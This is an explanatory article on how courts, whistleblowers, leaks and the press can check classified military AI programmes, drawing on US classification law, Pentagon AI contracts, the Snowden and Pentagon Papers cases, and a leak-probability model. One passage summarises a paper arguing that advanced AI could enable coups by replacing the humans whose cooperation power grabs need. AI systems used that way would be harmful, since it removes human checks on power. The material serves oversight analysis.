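# Courts, leaks and the press as checks on classified AI programmes

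## What a classified AI programme is and why outsiders cannot see into it

A classified AI programme is the training or use of an artificial intelligence model whose existence, data, purpose or results a state keeps secret by law. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through computers to set its weights, the numbers that make it up, and deploy it by putting the finished model to use. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a copy on a closed military network can operate unobserved by the company that built it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, since 2024, and several more companies have now agreed to supply them for secret networks.

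People outside government have learned about earlier secret technologies from insiders who leaked documents, reporters who pieced programmes together from publicly available traces, and litigants who persuaded judges to look at evidence the public could not see. How much these methods could reveal about a secret AI model depends on what the state is hiding and from whom. This account starts with the American rules because the American record is by far the fullest.

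### How classification works in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic rules. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, if it falls within listed subjects such as military plans or intelligence methods, and if the official can identify or describe the harm to national security that its release could cause. The level depends on the expected harm, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

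The power to make that first judgement, called original classification authority, belongs to the president, the vice-president, agency heads and the officials they name. Hundreds of officials hold it, according to an Air Force notice reported by Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Everyone else with access classifies derivatively, so an analyst who summarises a Secret report must mark the summary Secret. This works for documents, but it is less obvious how anyone would mark the weights of a model trained on thousands of reports at different levels. A cautious official would presumably give the whole model the highest marking of any report used to train it.

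The Air Force admitted in the same notice to frequent over-classification, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI-aided system. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that the concern about over-classification was justified but that such a system might misclassify things faster. The Pentagon therefore probably hides some information about its AI out of habit. The executive order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people best placed to notice a breach are those with clearances.

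A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Before seeing any of it, the holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that someone who controls the information has decided that the person's official work requires it. A Top Secret clearance for work on satellite images therefore gives no right to read about a classified language model. Companies need clearances too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes similar divisions between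 the Pentagon's computer networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, SIPRNet classified material and JWICS top-secret material, and the last two have no connection to outside networks.

The secretary of defence and the heads of a few other departments may restrict access further by creating a special access programme when they find that the threat to particular information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules are too weak. Only named people get access, whatever clearances others hold. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes publicly and keeps the existence of others secret. Federal law requires it to report on them to the defence committees of Congress every year, but for the most sensitive ones the secretary may waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. There is no public evidence that a frontier model is inside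 such a programme, but there might well be none even if one were.

### What is publicly known to exist

Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, is the best documented case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) states that agencies had been using Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. It also states that the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov since March 2025, and that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) dates Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, to June 2025, about three months after the department started using the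 models.

On 1 May 2026, the U.S. Department of War widened access to its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on those networks "for lawful operational use". Some accounts count seven companies because Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) explains that Level 6 refers to networks that handle secret data, while Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and the department did not give dates or payments. The announcement therefore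 established that the companies had permission but revealed very little about what was running on the networks.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, disclosed some of this in September, when he told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company over limits on military use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quoted him as saying that troops on Maven, Palantir's military data system, had been using newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. This is one official's account, and he was defending his own policy, but it is fairly specific. The evidence that the National Security Agency used Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that was not yet public in May, is weaker. Breaking Defense could say only that the agency was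 "reportedly" using it.

Training on classified data is further off, or at least less visible. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, accredited data centres would bring together a copy of a model and the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

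A model's weights do not change when it reads a secret report to answer a question, but training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments does change them, so the model retains some of that information. Everything public about the plan for such training traces back to a single outlet and an official it did not name. No news report up to late November 2026 appears to say that the training has begun.

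### The parts of a model that a state can hide

Several different things about a model can be classified, and a government can disclose one while keeping the rest secret. It can admit that a model exists, as it did with the eight companies, and still withhold the training data. For an ordinary commercial model, keeping that data secret mostly protects the company's trade secrets, while for a military version it would protect the state's intelligence.

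The weights of a model trained only on commercial and public data hold no state secrets, however valuable they are to the company. Classified training would change that too. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* relays a concern from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department shared one such model, he said, people could use it to get information they aren't cleared to see. The same worry would apply to an outside expert who asked a court for permission to question the model, because nobody could promise in advance that the answers would be harmless.

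Test results are another separate matter, as are the instructions that shape a model's conduct, from the text that operators place in front of it to the contract terms on what it may do. The public knows little about these. Anthropic has said that Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. OpenAI has published limits that it says its Pentagon contracts contain. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes them: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, no "high-stakes automated decisions". These are the company's descriptions of its own contracts, and outsiders cannot learn from them how anyone would detect a breach.

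The actual use of a classified model is the hardest part to see, even for the company that made it. The judge in the Anthropic case found that the company's limits on the department were purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and that it had no direct view of how the department used its model. Claude Gov does record a risk score for each prompt, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court order is one of the few places where the public can read about them. Because Anthropic cannot see how the model is used, there are far fewer possible witnesses. An engineer at the company may know how the model behaves in tests but not whether an analyst used it last week to choose a target, and the analyst may know nothing about the tests.

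### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem a "double black box", the title of her 2025 book. Official secrecy keeps people out, and those who do get in find a system whose own developers cannot fully trace how it gets from input to answer. The government's lawyers accepted the second point in the Anthropic litigation when they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

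Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, finds Deeks's book strongest on how classification and the opacity of AI compound each other. A government lawyer who has to judge whether an operation is legal will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn that analysts wrote a key intelligence report with AI tools, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. In a lecture summarised by Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks added that officials have long been able to avoid justifying a decision by pointing to classification, and can now also say that nobody can explain what the model did.

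Secrecy is easier to remove than the opacity of a neural network, because governments can choose to declassify information but cannot make a network intelligible by doing so. Patel points out that officials have published redacted opinions of the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance, about programmes they had hidden for years, and she infers that they could say more about AI than people commonly assume. Many of the questions a citizen might ask can be answered from paper records, without understanding the network: who approved the model for this purpose, what the contract forbade, whether anyone tested it first and what the error rate was. The network's opacity matters when the question is why the model produced one particular output, or whether it would do so again.

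### Why the inside overseers are not enough

Three groups inside government are responsible for scrutinising classified AI programmes on the public's behalf. Congress writes the budgets and can demand reports, inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and government lawyers advise on whether a planned action is legal. All can hold clearances, but they depend heavily on what the executive branch chooses to show them.

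A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the defence secretary, dated 6 July 2026, shows how this works in practice. Warren (2026) complained that, despite earlier requests, the department had given Congress no meaningful detail about how it would use the eight companies' models, what tests it had run or what safeguards it had adopted. She asked for the full contract language. Warren opposes the administration, and committee leaders may have had secret briefings that she could not mention, but a sitting senator was still asking in public for documents that an overseer would need from the start.

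The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, got further in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office's auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and the auditors relied on a questionnaire and did not examine the systems themselves, but the answers hardly suggest that anyone inside the Pentagon has the matter under control.

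Courts and the press matter because neither works for the executive. A newspaper can publish information that a committee chair has promised not to repeat, and a judge can order an official to produce a record he wants to withhold. Sometimes the courts help the press. *The Intercept*, an American investigative outlet, sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Biddle (2026) reported on what it obtained in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. But both institutions act slowly and late. Judges must wait for someone to bring a case and then, as Deeks stressed in her lecture, tend to defer to the government on national security.

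### What an outside check needs

An outside check needs four things, and a programme can defeat it by withholding any one of them. The four can come from different people, so a reporter may supply one and a judge another.

Outsiders can sue over a programme or ask about it only if they know it exists. The eight agreements meet this condition because the Pentagon announced them, but a model inside an unacknowledged special access programme would not.

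Someone must also be entitled to act. A newspaper needs the legal freedom to publish, and a plaintiff needs the right to bring the case, which in the United States usually means showing a concrete personal injury. Anthropic could show that it was losing business, but a person whom a secret model had put on a watch list might never find out, and so could not show an injury.

The person entitled to act needs access to evidence: the contract, the test results, and the record of users' prompts and the model's answers. For Claude Gov, some of this evidence is in risk scores that the company itself cannot access.

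A judge can read a contract or a memorandum without help. To understand a log of ten thousand prompts or a set of model weights, the judge would need an expert with both the technical skill and a security clearance, and the government decides who gets the clearance.

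## Leaks and whistleblowers: how secrets get out

An insider can reveal that a programme exists and provide documents that prove what it does. In the United States, an insider can lawfully take a complaint to officials with the right clearances, which normally keeps the secret inside the government. But disclosing the secret to a reporter is almost always a crime.

### The lawful route

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report wrongdoing, but it excludes the intelligence agencies. Congress filled part of the gap with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that intelligence employees and contractors who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can use the act to report it to their agency's inspector general. The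 Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* defines the term to include a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, or a breach of a law or executive order. Under the statute, the problem must concern an intelligence activity that involves classified information, and differences of opinion about public policy do not count. An analyst who finds that the agency ran a language model on Americans' messages without legal authority therefore probably has an urgent concern, while one who merely thinks it unwise to let a model rank targets does not.

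The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on a distorted version, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must still notify the agency head first and follow the head's instructions on handling the classified information.

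In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence community, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers advised him that the call was not an intelligence activity under his authority. The complaint got through because Atkinson was willing to tell the congressional intelligence committees that it existed, without revealing its contents. The administration released it within weeks under heavy political pressure, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April because of his role.

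The 1998 act set out a process for complaints but offered no specific protections against retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*, although the intelligence director describes the act as a way to report "without suffering reprisal". President Obama issued the first specific protections in 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids agencies to retaliate against anyone who makes a lawful disclosure, including by revoking their security clearance, which usually ends a career in intelligence. The agency's inspector general reviews a claim of reprisal first, and the employee can then ask the inspector general for the intelligence agencies for an external review. The external reviewers can recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides whether to grant it. Congress wrote the main protections into statute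 in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

Many of the people who understand a classified model best work for the company that made it. Those on intelligence contracts can use the 1998 act, and a separate statute protects the staff of other defence contractors when they report serious abuses or dangers to an inspector general or a member of Congress. But engineers can report only what they know about, and Anthropic's staff cannot directly see how the military uses Claude.

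A complaint that succeeds by this route may still leave the public uninformed. The U.S. Congress designed the 1998 procedure to let employees report to Congress while "safeguarding the classified information involved".

### The Espionage Act and the leaker's motives

An insider who leaks to a reporter risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which the American Constitution Society (2017) calls the primary law that officials use against unauthorised disclosures. Its central provisions make it a crime to wilfully pass information relating to the national defence to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The provisions predate the modern classification system and cover people who inform a newspaper as well as those who sell secrets to a foreign power.

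A defendant cannot win acquittal by arguing that the public needed to know. Courts have read "wilfully" to mean that the person knew the disclosure was unlawful, even if they hoped it would do good. Samuel Morison, a navy intelligence analyst who gave satellite photographs to a British defence magazine, argued that Congress had aimed the law at spies. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1988 because it found no exception for the press in the text. It also found that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not shield an employee who had taken secrets he had promised in writing to keep. Courts rule this way because they are reluctant to let every employee, or every jury, overrule the officials responsible for classification.

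Those officials do not have to weigh the public interest either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that an official may classify information even when the benefits of disclosing it would plainly outweigh the harm. A leaker can therefore be convicted without anyone in authority having considered the document's value to the public. Judges can consider motive at sentencing, and the judge in Chelsea Manning's court-martial deferred most of the evidence about motive to that stage.

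Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and received a 35-year prison sentence in 2013. Obama cut the sentence short after she had spent about seven years in custody. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), mailed a single report on Russian hacking of American election systems to *The Intercept* and received five years and three months in 2018. Daniel Hale, a former air force analyst who gave a reporter documents about drone killings, received three years and nine months in 2021. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared military secrets with an online chat group he wanted to impress, and he received 15 years in 2024.

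Winner's sentence for leaking one report was eighteen months longer than Hale's for leaking more than a dozen documents, so neither the volume of material nor its public value predicts the penalty very well. Winner, Hale and Teixeira all pleaded guilty, so no jury heard their reasons. These cases give an engineer considering leaking evidence about a secret model little reason to think a good motive would keep her out of prison.

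### How Snowden did it

Edward Snowden worked on the NSA's computer systems in Hawaii, first for the contractor Dell and then, from spring 2013, for Booz Allen Hamilton. System administrators need wide access to keep machines running, and he used his to copy a large number of documents onto portable storage. He and the government have never agreed on how many he took.

Edward Snowden began writing anonymously to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist at the *Guardian*, in December 2012. Greenwald was slow to set up the encryption he asked for, so Snowden approached the film-maker Laura Poitras. She brought in Barton Gellman, who wrote for the *Washington Post*. In May 2013 Snowden flew to Hong Kong, where he met Poitras, Greenwald and a second *Guardian* reporter, Ewen MacAskill, in early June. On 5 June the *Guardian* published a secret court order for the telephone records of Verizon's customers,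 and four days later Snowden revealed his name. Prosecutors charged him that month with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, but by then journalists in several countries had copies of the documents. He flew to Moscow and has lived in Russia since.

Snowden said he gave the documents to journalists, rather than putting everything online himself, because he wanted them to judge what the public should see. He also said he had raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA released one email, in which he asked a question about legal authorities, and said it had found no other complaint. As a contractor in 2013, he would in any case have had weaker whistleblower protection than an employee.

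Snowden's method would only partly carry over to a secret AI programme. An administrator of the computers that run a classified model could copy files without understanding the model. Many of Snowden's documents were briefing slides and legal orders that a reporter could read, and a contract or test report for an AI system would be just as readable. But a newsroom couldn't make sense of the model's weights without the computers and specialists to run them. Leaking the weights could also give the model to a foreign government.

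### Why most leakers go free

The government prosecutes very few leakers. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, eight of them under Obama. Even among leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department or that officials documented publicly, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment. There have been more cases since 2013, including those against Winner, Hale and Teixeira, but they remain rare compared with the secrets that officials and reporters in Washington share every day.

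The usual explanation for why leakers are rarely prosecuted is that they are hard to identify and a trial may expose more secrets. Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, interviewed officials and journalists and concluded that this was only part of the explanation, since agencies reported only a small share of leaks to the Justice Department in the first place. He thinks senior officials tolerate leaking because they use it themselves. They plant information that helps their policies, and they also make disclosures with only partial, unwritten permission, which he calls "pleaks". If prosecutors pursued every genuine leak, readers would know that any unpunished disclosure had been officially approved, and planted stories would lose much of their value.

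On this account, tolerance of leaks mainly benefits senior officials. Pozen knew of no senior policymaker who had been accused of unlawfully revealing thousands of pages. Reporters believe senior officials without documents, while junior officials have to hand documents over to be taken seriously. The form of the leak may also matter in court, because at least one judge set prosecutors a higher burden for spoken information than for documents. Readers could not tell whether the unnamed defence official who told MIT Technology Review about plans to train models on classified data was a leaker, a plant or something in between.

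Pozen also says that none of the people indicted under Obama had used the whistleblowing procedure in the statute. This is a little unfair to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who took his concerns to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff before he spoke to a newspaper. Prosecutors dropped the most serious charges against him in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubts that the leniency is deliberate, at least towards truly unauthorised leaks. He argues that seasoned observers can usually guess who planted a story by asking whom it helps, so prosecutors need not spare real leakers to disguise planted stories. He gives more weight to the constraints on enforcement. If the Justice Department routinely demanded reporters' records, sources would turn to publishers abroad, and a crackdown brings an administration bad publicity.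 Pozen's theory seems to better explain why agencies leave some anonymous briefings uninvestigated, and Sagar's why they show restraint after a seriously damaging leak. A leak exposing illegal surveillance by a secret model would be seriously damaging, and its source could expect a serious investigation.

In *Secrets and Leaks*, his book of the same year, Sagar considers whether leakers ought to have this power. He argues that official overseers lack the information they need to judge the executive's claims, so disclosure by insiders, which he calls "bitter medicine", is the main way to uncover hidden wrongdoing. But nobody elects leakers or checks their choice of documents, and the public sees only what they have picked, so it cannot be sure which disclosures to believe. He would excuse a leak that exposes an abuse of authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence and does not endanger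 the public disproportionately. The leak should also be as narrow as possible, and the leaker should come forward by name unless the wrongdoing is gross.

In his 2014 review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, applies these conditions to Snowden, who meets most of them. The disputed conditions concern the danger to the public, which may be unknowable, and the scope, since Snowden took far more than he needed to document the bulk collection of telephone records. Aftergood is more troubled by Snowden's refusal to answer for his actions in court. He also thinks the book gives up on official reform too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, a review panel within the executive branch completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. Those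 rates are impressive, but they concern records that somebody already knew enough to request, whereas a leak can reveal a programme whose existence nobody suspected.

### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can stay silent. He wanted to test conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing, but the formula can describe any secret that a single insider could expose. With N people in the know, the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is

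L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where p is the chance that one given person reveals it in one year, on purpose or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, and one minus that is the chance that at least one does not. Grimes uses the result as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts the rate into a probability over t years.

To estimate p he took three secrets that did come out. They were PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet users' data, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the odds of exposure had reached at least even by the time each became public, and worked backwards. For PRISM he counted the whole NSA staff of 30,000 over six years, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The FBI case,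 with 500 people and also six years, gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure in order to favour the secret-keepers. The difference between the two over five years is enormous:

| People who know | Exposed within five years, p = 4.09 in a million | Exposed within five years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 4.0% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

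A rough guess at the number of insiders can change the estimate of p as much as any real difference in how well people keep secrets. Most NSA employees presumably knew nothing of PRISM. If 1,000 knew about it, the same leak after the same six years implies a p of about 123 in a million, thirty times the published figure.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, shows the same problem. It employed some 130,000 people at its peak and ran for about three years before the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. With the low value of p, the formula gives a 71% chance of exposure in that time, yet the public did not find out. This one case does not refute the formula, which still gives a 29% chance that the secret would hold. But most of the workers did not know what they were building, and if only 2,000 did, the chance of exposure falls to 2.4%.

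Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, passed details of it to the Soviet Union. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a column about the mysterious city in New Mexico, but the wartime press largely complied with official requests for silence. The formula treats any leak as the end of the secret, but the public remained ignorant of this secret even after it had reached a foreign power and, in garbled form, a newspaper.

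A deeper weakness is that all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Programmes that are still hidden cannot enter the sample, so people look more likely to leak than they are. Suppose that for every programme like PRISM that came out within six years, nine others of the same size stayed hidden. The chance of exposure would then be 10%, where Grimes assumed at least 50%, and p would fall to about 0.6 in a million. Grimes concedes that this bias may exist but expects his generous headcounts to outweigh it. Hagen (2022) replies in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can know what fraction of secrets come out, because nobody can count the ones that haven't. He adds that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose, as the bomb's did.

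In *Correction*, a note published in March 2016, Grimes fixed the formula for groups that change in size. The original formula let the chance of exposure fall as insiders died, as though an exposed secret could become hidden again. The corrected formula adds up the risk from each period, so the total can only rise. The formula for groups of constant size did not change, so the table is unaffected.

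The numbers are too uncertain to forecast when a particular programme will be exposed, but they are more useful for comparison. If p stays the same, cutting the number of insiders by 90% also cuts a small risk of exposure by about 90%.

### How many people a secret AI project needs

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) credited nearly 300 people, and Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) listed more than 500. Both companies built their models from scratch. The classified training that the Pentagon has discussed would start from an existing model, so a few dozen engineers could probably carry it out, together with the officials who chose the data and approved the work. A data centre's builders and power suppliers know that it exists but have no reason to know what runs inside.

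Automation could leave even fewer people in a position to refuse an order or tell anyone about it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and that advanced AI could do enough of the work to remove that need. If AI systems also did most of the research on their successors, a handful of leaders might control a project that once took hundreds of staff.

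Suppose a secret project employs 200 people for two years and then, thanks to automation, only 20 for the next three. With the corrected formula, the five-year chance of exposure is about 0.2% for the low value of p and 10% for the high one, roughly half of what it would be if all 200 had stayed. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first two years, before the staff shrinks. The calculation ignores the risk that the 180 people who leave may still talk, and it assumes that p stays the same. Leaders could lower p by keeping the most loyal people. But members of a small team would probably each understand the whole project, as few workers on the Manhattan Project did, and so would have more to reveal.

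### What the new AI whistleblower laws protect

Ordinary whistleblower law has a gap even where nothing is classified. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Whistleblower laws generally protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried these employees were not yet illegal.

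California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. It doesn't protect them if they go to the press. Its general definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a state cannot authorise what the Espionage Act forbids. A draft federal package would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that SB 53 is among the laws the package would replace with federal rules.

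The proposed federal law would go further in some ways. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. It would also protect people who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to national security, even if no law forbids the conduct. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a suitable person at their employer. If the employer retaliated, they could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill as an answer to company agreements that deter staff from going to the government, and no contract could waive the rights it grants. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according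 to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

However, the bill protects only a "lawful act", a limit that matters greatly for classified programmes. It does not mention classified information or give anyone a right to disclose it. An engineer with a clearance who took evidence to an inspector general entitled to see it would probably be protected. If she sent the same file to a congressional office where nobody had clearance to read it, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The bill would probably not help an analyst employed by the NSA, because it defines an employer as someone engaged in commerce. She would then have to rely on the 1998 act and the 2012 directive.

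## What the law lets the press publish, and how it pursues sources

American law is much more lenient towards a newspaper that prints a secret than towards the employee who leaked it. The government can ask a court to forbid a story, prosecute the publisher afterwards, or pursue the reporter's sources. Judges have very rarely forbidden a story and prosecutors have never convicted a newspaper of publishing defence secrets, so officials concentrate on identifying sources.

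### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, which grew to about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, had worked on the study and began photocopying it in 1969. He failed to get senators to release it, and in March 1971 he showed it to Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*, who copied it without his permission. Ellsberg held back the four volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks.

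The *Times* ran its first article on 13 June 1971. Two days later the Nixon administration persuaded Murray Gurfein, a federal judge in New York, to halt the series temporarily. Such an order, which forbids publication in advance, is called a prior restraint. American courts regard it as worse than punishment afterwards because the public never sees the suppressed material. Gurfein held a closed hearing and pressed the government's witnesses to identify passages that would do serious harm. Their answers did not satisfy him, and he refused to extend the ban, but an appeals court kept it in place while the case continued. By then Ellsberg was supplying other newspapers, so stopping the *Times* no longer kept the material secret.

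On 30 June, 17 days after the first article, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States*. The Court's three-paragraph joint opinion held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban. All nine justices also wrote separately, and they disagreed about when a ban would be lawful. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have forbidden bans altogether. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart and Byron White were not convinced that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had considered giving the government the power to ban publication and had refused.

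The three dissenters thought the courts had moved far too fast. One of them, John Harlan, would have had judges check little more than whether the subject concerned foreign affairs and whether a cabinet secretary had personally judged the harm. The newspapers won, but no majority held that bans on publication are always unlawful. A government with proof of immediate harm, or a statute authorising the ban, would have a better case.

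A report that a secret AI model had misidentified targets, or that an agency had run it on citizens' messages without authority, would probably fall well short of Stewart's test. It might embarrass the programme's officials or end the programme, but Stewart did not mean that kind of damage.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had pieced the design together from public literature, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was shutting citizens out of the debate on nuclear arms. The Department of Energy saw a draft and asked for deletions. The magazine refused, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred publication.

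Warren gave several reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg's documents were historical, while the article was technical and might save a medium-sized country time in building a bomb. He saw no reason why the public needed such details for an informed debate. He also had a statute that allowed the injunction, whereas the Supreme Court had no such statute in 1971. If he wrongly stopped the article, the magazine would lose some of its freedom for a while, but he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

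The ban lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter that revealed much of the same design, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether Warren had been right, so *United States v. Progressive* is weak authority in later cases.

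### Could "born secret" cover an AI model?

Warren's statute was the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It creates a category called "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and other special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category until officials release it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. On the government's reading, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books.

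Restricted data covers only nuclear matters, so it does not include the weights of an ordinary AI model or a method of training one. If a weapons laboratory trained a model on bomb designs and the model could reproduce them, its weights would probably qualify. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act might also cover a commercial model that worked out a secret detail of bomb design from public sources, in which case its owner would hold restricted data without knowing it. Nobody seems to have tested that reading in court. For secrets outside the nuclear field, officials must rely on the executive order on classification, which does not cover a company's own training method unless the company developed it for the government or gave the government control of it. Congress would have to pass a new law to make frontier AI "born secret".

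The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only through the patent system. Defence agencies screen patent applications, and if one concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, agencies can renew it, and roughly 6,000 are in force. Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully publishes the invention faces up to two years in prison, and this seems to include reporters.

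In 1978 the patent office used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and the university protested, and the office lifted the order within weeks. The office could impose a similar order on a new way of training AI models if the developer applied for a patent. But a company can avoid the act by keeping the method as a trade secret, as AI companies commonly do. The act would be even less useful against a leak of model weights, since nobody would try to patent them.

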